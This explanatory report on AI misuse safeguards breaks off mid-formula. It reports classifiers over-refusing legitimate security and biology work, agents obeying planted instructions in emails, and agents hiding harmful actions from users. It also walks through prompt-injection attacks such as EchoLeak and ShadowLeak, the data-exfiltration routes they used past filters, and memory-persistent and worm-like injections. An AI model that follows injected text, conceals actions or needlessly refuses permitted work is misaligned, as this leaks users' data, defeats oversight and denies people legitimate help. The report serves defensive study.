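| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better confirm who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
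| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, though the margin still catches some |

In the high-risk category, a security consultant with a signed contract and a thief may type the same request. They differ in who they are and whether the system's owner has agreed, which even a better classifier could not determine from the text. The category's boundary also depends partly on what rival models can do, so a request that counts as high-risk today may be low-risk in a few months.

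### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier is wrong about most of what it blocks. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. It blocks 95 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 9% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

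In general, if r is the share of requests that are harmful, s the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks, the share of blocks that are correct is

r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f).

Because harmful requests are so rare, the share of blocks that are correct depends far more on the false positive rate f than on the detection rate s. Catching every harmful request would raise that share only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 16%.

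A classifier can be worth using even if most of its blocks are wrong. This one makes about 10.5 wrong blocks for each correct one, so it is worth using if answering a harmful request does more than 10.5 times as much damage as refusing a harmless one. Helping with a biological weapon easily exceeds that threshold. Widening the margin is harder to justify, because each extra block is less likely to be correct. If a wider margin stops 3 more harmful requests and 10,000 more harmless ones, it blocks over 3,000 harmless requests for each extra harmful one.

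The same arithmetic explains why companies review accounts as well as single requests. If false positives were independent, a harmless user who sent 20 requests would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of three or more blocks, so three blocks would be strong evidence against an account. The evidence is weaker in practice because a virologist's requests, for example, resemble each other, and if the classifier misjudges one, it will probably misjudge the next.

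### Who pays for the protection

False positives most affect people who work in the fields that the classifiers guard. When Fable 5 came out, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, complained that it rejected anything remotely related to security, even requests to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards, as SC Media reported. These are individual complaints from around the launch and don't show how often the classifiers make mistakes. But Anthropic lists secure coding as a benign use, so Suiche's example was a mistake even by the company's standards.

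Biologists faced greater restrictions, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. Anthropic said the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months. In August 2026 it rewrote the biology constitution with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related hand-overs by about 85% in testing. Users could now ask Fable 5 about symptoms and lab results, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

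The cut was so large that most of the earlier blocks probably protected very little. It also shows that a developer can remove many false positives by describing harmless uses more carefully, while still blocking dangerous ones. False positives have fallen less in cybersecurity. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking. It still reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though more blocks than Opus 5.

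Anthropic has turned to checking the identity of professionals. Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Security teams can also apply for advanced cyber capabilities on some of the company's cheaper models. Verification provides information that a classifier can't get from text. It helps established laboratories more than students or independent researchers, who may find it harder to prove a legitimate purpose.

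Classifiers do provide protection, but it is hard to measure how much. One of Anthropic's outside partners found that Fable 5 complied with none of its single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. A bounty programme of over 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak. However, CNAS reports that UK AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, so those results are better evidence of protection against casual attackers than against experts.

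Partial protection can still matter when a project has many steps. Sharma and colleagues sketched a model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on their most successful tester. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at every step of a ten-step project is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The researchers offer this only as an illustration, and an attacker who can retry a step or look elsewhere will do better.

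That makes the trade-off most favorable for biological weapons, where the work takes many steps, an amateur can't easily check an answer, and the worst outcome is catastrophic. It is less favorable for cybersecurity, because attackers can often test code within seconds and defenders need much of the same help. Blocking a defender also harms security if a flaw stays open as a result. Passing the request to a weaker model reduces that harm for routine work, but not for the difficult flaws that a defender would most want the stronger model to find.

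## How a jailbreak report took Claude Fable 5 out of service

In June 2026, a report of one jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone three days after releasing it. The company and the government disagreed about the jailbreak's severity and had no agreed way to measure it.

### From release to suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strict classifiers. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Before the launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers to attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend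 access* (2026).

The fullest account of what happened next is Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which relies largely on unnamed sources. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials to share a report on how it had jailbroken the new model. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. One official said the administration then spent hours early Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Both accounts could be true, but they give different impressions of how much chance Anthropic had to respond.

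The government's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It relied on export controls, which the US normally uses to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers, and barred all foreign nationals from using either model, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. CNAS describes the order as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

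Export controls are a poor way to stop a jailbreak. Applied as written, the order would have let any American keep using Amazon's technique while locking out security teams in allied countries. It stopped the jailbreak only because Anthropic couldn't apply it that way.

### What the Amazon researchers found

Anthropic wrote on 30 June that the Amazon researchers' prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Its earlier statement had described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

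Anthropic then tested other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. If these results are right, an attacker could have got the information in these particular answers elsewhere, without a jailbreak.

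Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and largely agreed with Anthropic. She told Axios that officials' reaction was "way out of line" with the report's contents. She thought the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and that AI models need to answer such questions for defenders to keep up with attackers. Her assessment should be treated with some caution because Anthropic gave her the report, but she is the only named outside expert in the coverage who had read it.

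Officials mostly made their case anonymously. According to CNAS, the administration said the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner". An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company had dismissed the finding as isolated. The source also said the government would not have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

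The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic assessed what the jailbreak had produced, while officials worried about what the model could do if its safeguards failed. A simple request that gets past the classifiers and finds easy flaws in one codebase might find much harder flaws in another, and comparing the model with weaker ones on the first codebase can't rule that out. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. That supports Anthropic's position, but it covers only what the technique had done so far.

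This worry is hard to dismiss because the classifiers have a difficult distinction to make. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can find, but to refuse to find those that only a top expert could. A request to fix whatever is wrong with some code can read the same in both cases. A classifier may be able to tell them apart only once the model has begun to describe the flaw, and even then it has to estimate what those other models could have found.

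The exploit code is also awkward for Anthropic because its own list of restricted uses classes exploit development as high-risk, and the company says it blocks automatic exploit generation. Anthropic called the jailbreak a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work, but in that one case the safeguards seem to have let through something they were meant to stop, even if the result was harmless. The statement of 12 June had mentioned only the discovery of flaws.

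Public accounts also differ on how many jailbreaks there were. CNAS writes that officials heard of jailbreaks by researchers at Amazon and several other companies. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one jailbreak. Several independent jailbreaks within three days of launch would have been much stronger evidence of weak safeguards than a single one. But the other companies may only have been passing on Amazon's finding.

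The complaint that Anthropic declined to withdraw the model is well supported, since the company itself argued that a recall was unjustified. The complaint that it declined to fix the jailbreak is harder to judge, because training and testing a new classifier took until the end of June. Within 90 minutes, Anthropic could probably have done little except tighten its existing classifiers or take the model down.

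More broadly, Anthropic argued that all safeguards in the industry have narrow jailbreaks, so a rule that one such jailbreak justifies a recall would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer. The premise about jailbreaks is sound, given that Davies's team at UK AISI had jailbroken every model it had tested. But the government could avoid halting all those releases by applying the rule only to models with Mythos-level abilities, which is roughly what the official described to Axios. The official said developers of such models would have to go through the administration before release, which another person familiar with the matter called "a de-facto licensing regime".

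### How the dispute ended

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The public had used it for less than four days before losing access for nearly three weeks.

The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working closely with the government. The company reports that the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. In a very small share of cases, the model may still answer, but without enough detail to help an attacker. But the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

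The 99% figure applies to the technique as Amazon reported it, and a variation might get past the safeguards more often. The figure is also a poor guide to the risk from a persistent attacker, who can keep trying, so the lack of detail in the answers that get through matters as much as the blocking rate.

Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, it was one of the models that could also find the flaws described in the Amazon report, so the fix may do little to stop an attacker from finding them. The fix matters more in harder cases, where Fable 5 could find something that Opus 4.8 would miss. Those were the cases that could justify the government's concern, though nobody has shown publicly that the original technique worked in them.

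According to Anthropic's announcement, researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The announcement gives no test results. If CAISI did think this of the old safeguards, its view is hard to reconcile with its own department's decision to restrict the model.

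Anthropic also promised to give designated government agencies early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its engineers will help the agencies test both. It promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, to share the new defences so that officials can test them independently, and to provide dedicated research teams and computing power for government testing. Separately, it set up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and a programme through which outside researchers can submit jailbreaks.

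These commitments should make it less likely that officials first hear of a serious jailbreak from another company. They don't establish how serious a jailbreak must be before the government may order a model offline.

### Two ways to grade a jailbreak

Anthropic blamed some of the confusion on the lack of a common standard for rating the severity of jailbreaks, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. After Fable 5 returned to service, Anthropic published an early draft of this standard, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

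A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for help at the level of an expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts. The score falls if the model produces many wrong answers that only an expert could weed out.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or types of attack that the technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero.
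- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little skill and effort someone who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher is keeping confidential, gets zero.

The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if, for example, the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or the developer had no quick way to block the technique.

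A score of zero on the capability gain axis ends the process and makes the jailbreak CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in very widely used logging software. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, would have helped an attacker a great deal. The same finding would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

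By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the capability gain was zero or close to it, so the scale would probably have settled the June dispute in the company's favour. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is still a sensible way to estimate the extra harm it makes possible, but the score depends on what the testers try. If they test a powerful jailbreak only on easy code, it will look harmless until someone uses it on something harder.

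Another drawback of the moving baseline is that governments can't use the scale to judge whether models in general have become too dangerous. Suppose five companies release models that can all find the same dangerous flaw. A jailbreak of any one of them scores zero because the other four are available, even though the five together have made attacks much easier. A company can still use the scale to decide how urgently to fix a particular jailbreak.

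CNAS published its own proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It also has four axes, and they overlap with Anthropic's.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the help? | Capability gain beyond existing tools | Unlocks, which rank low if the ability is already available |
| How many requests does it work on? | Breadth across cyber targets and tasks | Universality, from a single prompt to several unrelated fields |
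| Does it keep working in longer tasks? | No separate axis | Depth, from one exchange to long agentic work |
| How much effort does an attack take? | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis |
| Who could obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion, from one expert team to anyone who reads a published prompt |

The extra axis in CNAS's proposal, depth, matters because serious cyberattacks take many steps. Anthropic's draft partly covers depth under ease of weaponisation, since that score rises when the model does more of the work. CNAS's proposal doesn't directly measure the skill needed to use a jailbreak, and it gives no scores or rule for combining the axes. It also covers biological and chemical weapons, while Anthropic's draft covers only cybersecurity.

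A more important difference is who does the grading. Anthropic wrote its scale mainly so that developers could decide what to fix first and describe the risk to governments. CNAS wants a permanent process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each new jailbreak, try variations, test it on models from different companies and then assess its severity. The response could range from a patch to identity checks or, in the worst cases, an end to public access. In June, someone other than Anthropic would have tested whether weaker models could do the same thing, which was the central factual question. Trying variations would also have shown whether the technique worked on harder code.

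It is unclear whether companies or the government have adopted either scheme. Neither had official force when published, and at the end of November Anthropic was still asking for a legal process for such cases. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Congress let the government block a model that poses an unacceptable risk, with "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Lifland (2026) supported that power in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, but doubted that any process could avoid contested judgement calls, given how immature the science of risk assessment is. The Amazon case supports this doubt, because officials would still have had to decide how much unproven risk to accept, although a formal process could have established what the jailbreak did.

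### The pause on general release

Amodei's essay, published on 30 November, also revealed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The pause delayed some launches. The company had found that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The government had forced a model offline in June over similar concerns about safeguards, but this time Anthropic chose to hold models back itself.

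Some news coverage confused this pause with another announcement in the same essay. Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next models from November until January at the earliest, to protect the models' parameters from theft and improve their alignment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, distinguishes the two. The training delay concerns models that don't exist yet and has a provisional end date, while the release pause depends on the classifiers and Amodei gave no end date for it.

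Amodei also gave no measurable standard for the classifiers when he announced the pause. He did not say what attack success rate would be low enough, how many hours of expert testing they must survive, or how many harmless requests they may block. Anthropic's June statement gives a rough guide to what the company wants. The company aimed to ensure that any jailbreak of Fable 5 would either be narrow or take extensive resources to find, and to catch successful attacks through monitoring.

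A more capable model makes this aim harder to meet, even if the classifiers perform as well as before. If one harmful request in a thousand gets through, that may be tolerable when an attacker could get the same answer from other models, but it is much worse when no other model can provide it. Anthropic's main defence in June was that weaker models could match what Fable 5 had done. That defence will apply to fewer of the failures of a model well ahead of its rivals.

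Anthropic could reduce the risk by widening the safety margin again, but that would block more legitimate work. Its decision to wait suggests that it thought either that a wider margin would not be enough or that it would block too much legitimate work. In the second case, the improved classifiers will have to separate harmful from harmless requests more accurately. As worded, the pause applies only to general release, so Anthropic could still give a new model to selected partners, as it did with Mythos 5.

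Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards work, and was moving more than 100 others. According to Johnson, outside evaluators from organisations including METR and SecureBio now have access similar to that of employees, so they may be able to check the company's progress. But Anthropic still decides when the classifiers are good enough. It could make that decision easier to check by publishing a target based on its own severity scale, such as how long expert testers must search before they find a jailbreak rated high or critical.

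## Prompt injection: instructions hidden in what an agent reads

The safeguards described so far mainly guard against a model's own users, but an agent also reads text that strangers wrote.

### One email, step by step

Suppose Priya, who runs a small business, asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email. The assistant can search her mailbox and send messages. One of the new emails is an invitation to a trade fair, which ends with instructions for any AI assistant that reads it to send Priya's latest supplier contract to the organiser and leave the invitation out of its summary.

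The software around the model fetches the twelve emails and adds them to a sequence that already contains the developer's rules and Priya's request. The model then predicts what comes next, which will often be a summary. But the sequence also contains a clear request for a document, and training has rewarded the model many times for carrying out clear requests. Markers label the emails as fetched material, though role-confusion experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that a passage's style can outweigh its label. Developers can't simply train the model to ignore every request in an email, because Priya may want it to act on some of them, such as a customer's request for a new delivery date.

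If the model follows the paragraph's instructions, it writes text that the software treats as tool calls, first to find the contract and then to send it. The software checks whether the assistant has permission to send email from Priya's account. Priya gave it that permission, so the software sends the contract. She then reads a summary of eleven emails and has no reason to suspect that a stranger has her prices and terms.

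The same trick can do much more damage. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of an email that asks an assistant to forward password-reset messages and then delete them, which could let the sender take over the user's other accounts.

Injected text can resemble a phishing message to an employee rather than an order to an AI. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built test pages with pop-ups that look like routine notices, such as a message that the user's session has expired. The button leads to a page or file that the attacker controls. An agent that works from screenshots can't see this, because the destination appears only in the page's code.

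### Why the user is the victim

A company that detects a jailbreak can suspend the account behind it. Suspension may not help against this prompt injection, because Priya has done nothing wrong and whoever wrote the invitation may not have an account with the company.

Refusal training and the safety classifiers described earlier also help less here. They are designed to stop dangerous content, and sending a contract to a business contact is a normal office task. It is harmful here only because Priya didn't ask for it. To catch the attack, a defence has to work out where the request came from, and models handle that information poorly.

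Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection. In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the comparison dangerous, because databases have a complete fix for SQL injection and language models have no complete fix for prompt injection. He prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that developers can reduce the risk but not remove it.

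He concludes that developers should assume a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of every tool the model can call. He also concludes that if a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after precautions, it may not be a good use for a language model.

David C also compares prompt injection to SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them. Developers adopted better habits only after a decade of breaches and leaks. He thinks a similar wave of attacks may follow if companies add language models to most applications as carelessly. The comparison is, if anything, too optimistic, because without a full fix, better habits would limit the damage from prompt injection but not end the attacks.

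### Three conditions for data theft

Willison argues that an agent is vulnerable to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Priya's assistant has all three. Without access to her mailbox, it could not read the contract. If it read only messages she had written, it would never see the stranger's paragraph. And if it had no way to send data out, it could not leak the contract.

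The third condition is the easiest to overlook, because an agent can send data out without sending an email. It can put the data into the address of a web page or image, and whoever runs the site receives the data when the agent or the user's browser requests that address. A link can also leak the data if the user clicks it.

A single tool can meet all three conditions. Willison describes a connector that gave agents access to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Anyone could write a comment on a public project, the agent could read the user's private projects, and it could publish proposed code changes containing what it had read. Users can also meet the conditions by accident when they connect several tools that are harmless separately. Willison points out that the companies selling those tools can't protect users from the risks of combining them.

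The three conditions are therefore a useful check on a proposed agent, but a hard one to pass, because each is also a reason to want an agent. An assistant that reads no outside email and sends nothing would be safe from this attack, but it would be of little use to Priya.

The conditions apply only to data theft. An injection can delete files or approve a payment even if the agent has no way to send data out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a scenario in which a fake marketing email makes an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. The user misses the deadline even though no data leaves the mailbox.

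### EchoLeak and the record of attacks

The best-documented case of such a theft in a commercial product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025. An outsider only had to send an employee one email, and the employee did not have to open it or click on anything.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack got past several safeguards in turn. Microsoft had a classifier that looked for injected instructions, but it missed the email, which read like an ordinary business request to its human recipient. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential material. The hidden instructions led it to put some of that material into the address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's filter removed outside links from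 Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise the format that the researchers used. When the employee's software displayed the answer, it tried to load the image. The software could contact only approved sites, so the researchers routed the request through an approved Microsoft service, which passed the data on.

The employee would have noticed a broken image at most. The email also included an instruction not to mention the email, so Copilot's answer didn't reveal where the problem came from.

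Microsoft began fixing the flaw in the spring and finished the repairs on its own servers in May. The researchers made the flaw public on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

EchoLeak is probably not the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from an AI product in service, although Reddy and Gujral describe it that way. Willison lists 14 earlier cases of the same kind of leak, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's browsing agent Operator in February 2025, including products from Google, Amazon, Slack and others. He says the companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. That protects customers from the particular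 attack, but the model may still follow injected instructions, and other researchers can look for another route.

ShadowLeak followed soon after EchoLeak and worked in a similar way. Researchers showed that hidden text in an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool search a connected Gmail inbox for sensitive data and send it to an outside web address. They reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

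Both attacks were demonstrations by researchers, and neither has a known victim. "Real-world" in the subtitle of Reddy and Gujral's paper means that the attack worked on a real product, not that a criminal used it. The lack of known victims is consistent with the small number of recorded incidents behind the OWASP ranking.

But a shortage of known victims is weaker evidence of safety here than it would be for ransomware, whose victims know they have been attacked. In ShadowLeak, the stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of the theft on its own computers or network. To notice EchoLeak, a victim would have had to connect a broken image with an email that Copilot never mentioned. Criminals could have used similar flaws without anyone noticing, though there is no evidence that they used these two.

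### Two public competitions

Public competitions give better measurements than lists of incidents because the organisers record failed attacks as well as successful ones. In spring 2025 the security firm Gray Swan, sponsored by UK AISI and several AI developers, offered $171,800 in prizes for attacks on AI agents with simulated tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Dziemian and colleagues report on a smaller follow-up competition, held in late 2025, in which every attack was a prompt injection.

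| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Who attacks | The user or a third party | A third party only |
| What counts as success | The agent breaks its rules | In most scenarios, the agent takes a harmful action and its answer hides this |

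About 3% of attempts succeeded in each competition, but the similarity means little because the tasks, models and definitions of success all differed.

In the first competition, participants who talked to the agent directly succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while those who planted text in something the agent read succeeded in 27.1%. For actions that the agent's rules prohibited, the figures were 4.2% and 36.8%. These rates exceed 3% because the organisers calculated them per session, not per attempt. Participants chose which attacks to try and where, so this was not a controlled comparison. Still, the gap is large, and it is what one would expect if developers had trained their models mainly to distrust users.

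In the second competition, the share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. On average, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that called software tools directly, 3.1% against agents that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.5% against coding agents.

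These rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because they count only attacks that also stayed hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those its answer also passed the checks for concealment. The most robust models took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts. Hidden attacks are more dangerous because a user who notices the problem may be able to undo it, though a sent email or a cleared payment can be hard to reverse even then.

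The attackers also had an easier task than they would outside the competition, because they could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to guess what Priya's assistant could do and what she would ask it to do. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often deployed agents fail.

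The low rates can also make models look safer than they are, because they mostly measure how hard it is to find a working attack. When the researchers reran attacks that had already succeeded against a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again on the same model. At a 0.5% success rate, a criminal could expect to find a working attack in about 200 private attempts against their own copy of the product, and could then send the same text to thousands of people. The attack would probably work less often on those people, because their conversations and tools would differ from the criminal's, but the 0.5% rate would likely understate their risk.

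Whether an attack works on other models depends partly on which model it was developed against. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model that anyone can attack in private, never worked on Opus 4.5. But the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. An attacker who beats the strongest model can therefore attack most of the others with little extra work.

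Some attacks also worked on new tasks with little change. One family of 63 nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Across all attempts, the most successful of 27 strategies was to imitate the model's reasoning, which worked 4.3% of the time. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' results on forged reasoning. However, most models in the competition had reasoning switched off, and the strategy might do better or worse with it on.

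Gray Swan has since repeated the competition, in early 2026 and again in April, June, July and August. By November it was running a three-week public bounty for injections against commercial agent software, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection, one of the sponsors. The change is useful because commercial agents have permissions, filters and confirmation steps that simulated ones may lack.

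AI agents now also act as attackers in such tests. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) set groups of agents to write injections and share their results on a leaderboard. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was a better attacker than weaker models. It made more use of the leaderboard to settle on promising strategies, and it was better at making the attacker's tool call look like a step the user's task required.

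### Rates for current models

Developers now publish the success rates of prompt injection attacks in system cards, their reports on tests of new models. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reported a 2.0% success rate for attackers given 15 attempts in a Gray Swan benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* lists the rates for Anthropic's other models, also within 15 attempts, as 2.6% for Mythos 5, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8. In a separate test of Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

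These results are good, but the headline in The Decoder overstates them. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a browser agent might meet, zero failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% (at the 95% confidence level). Attackers also don't choose their attacks at random. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

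The figures also measure different things. Anthropic's September tests of Fable 5.1 included the fallback that customers get, in which the older Opus 4.8 answers when a classifier blocks a request. That is a sensible way to test a product, but the result is for two models and a classifier combined. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of the system card, concludes that resistance to injection improved. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* likewise describes that model as significantly more robust than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Buyers can't use such comparisons between a company's own models to determine which company's agent is safer.

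### Injections that outlast a session

The attacks described so far end when the agent finishes its task. But many agents now keep notes between sessions so that users don't have to repeat their preferences, and an injection can get into those notes.

Suppose the trade-fair email had led Priya's assistant to record in its notes that a supplier had changed its bank account, instead of asking it to send anything. The assistant writes an accurate summary and the session ends. A month later, Priya asks it to pay that supplier. It consults its notes and pays the attacker. By then she may have deleted the email, and the note looks like something she told the assistant herself.

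Memory also makes Willison's three conditions harder to check. An agent might read untrusted web pages in one session and handle private data in another. Each session could look safe when examined alone, even though a note stored in memory connects them.

*MemHarmBench* (2026) tests injections that carry over between sessions. It ran two agent programs, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In about 56% of the eligible episodes where a third party had planted text, the agent adopted the attacker's choice, completed the user's task and showed nothing abnormal in its steps. A supervisor who checked only that the task was finished and the steps looked normal would have approved the work.

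OpenClaw adopted the attacker's choice more often than Claude Code, by 12.5 percentage points when both ran on GPT-5 and by 17 when both ran on Gemini. Switching models within the same program changed the rate by at most about 3 points. In this test, the software that decides what an agent stores and how it uses its notes mattered more than the choice of model. Neither model is current, and a comparison between a weak model and a very robust one might have given a different result.

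Something similar can happen within one long task when an agent runs out of room for its history and continues from a summary it writes, a process called compaction. Willison, in *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, discusses a case in which OpenAI found that some of its models, during training, had written injections aimed at themselves into these summaries. No outsider was involved, but the case shows that text in a summary can redirect the work that follows. An outsider's instruction that survived compaction could also be harder to recognize, because it would no longer look like part of a web page or email.

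Planted instructions can pass from one agent to another in the same way. A company might have one agent that researches suppliers on the web and a second that places orders. If the first agent copies a planted instruction into its report, the second may act on it because it has been set up to rely on those reports. This can happen even if the second agent has no access to the web.

An injection can also contain an instruction to copy the injected text into the messages an agent sends. Any agent that reads those messages may then do the same, so the text spreads like a computer worm. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2024 study of such worms in networks of agents. In their own competition, each attacker was limited to one planted text and one agent turn, so the success rates don't cover this kind of spread.

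## Protecting agents from prompt injection

Developers protect agents from planted instructions in three main ways. They train the model to give less weight to instructions from untrusted sources, they add detectors that inspect what the agent reads or is about to do, and they restrict what the agent can do. Training and detection depend on a model judging each piece of text correctly, so attackers look for text it misjudges. Restrictions can hold even when a model is fooled, but they also prevent some of the work people want the agent to do.

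### Training a model to rank instructions

OpenAI trains its models to follow an "instruction hierarchy". OpenAI's own system message outranks the developer who builds a product on the model, the developer outranks the user, and the user outranks anything a tool returns, such as an email or a web page. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking as a process of elimination. It starts with the set of all possible answers, B₀. Going from the most trusted source to the least, the instructions of source i allow a set of answers Cᵢ, and the set of acceptable answers becomes

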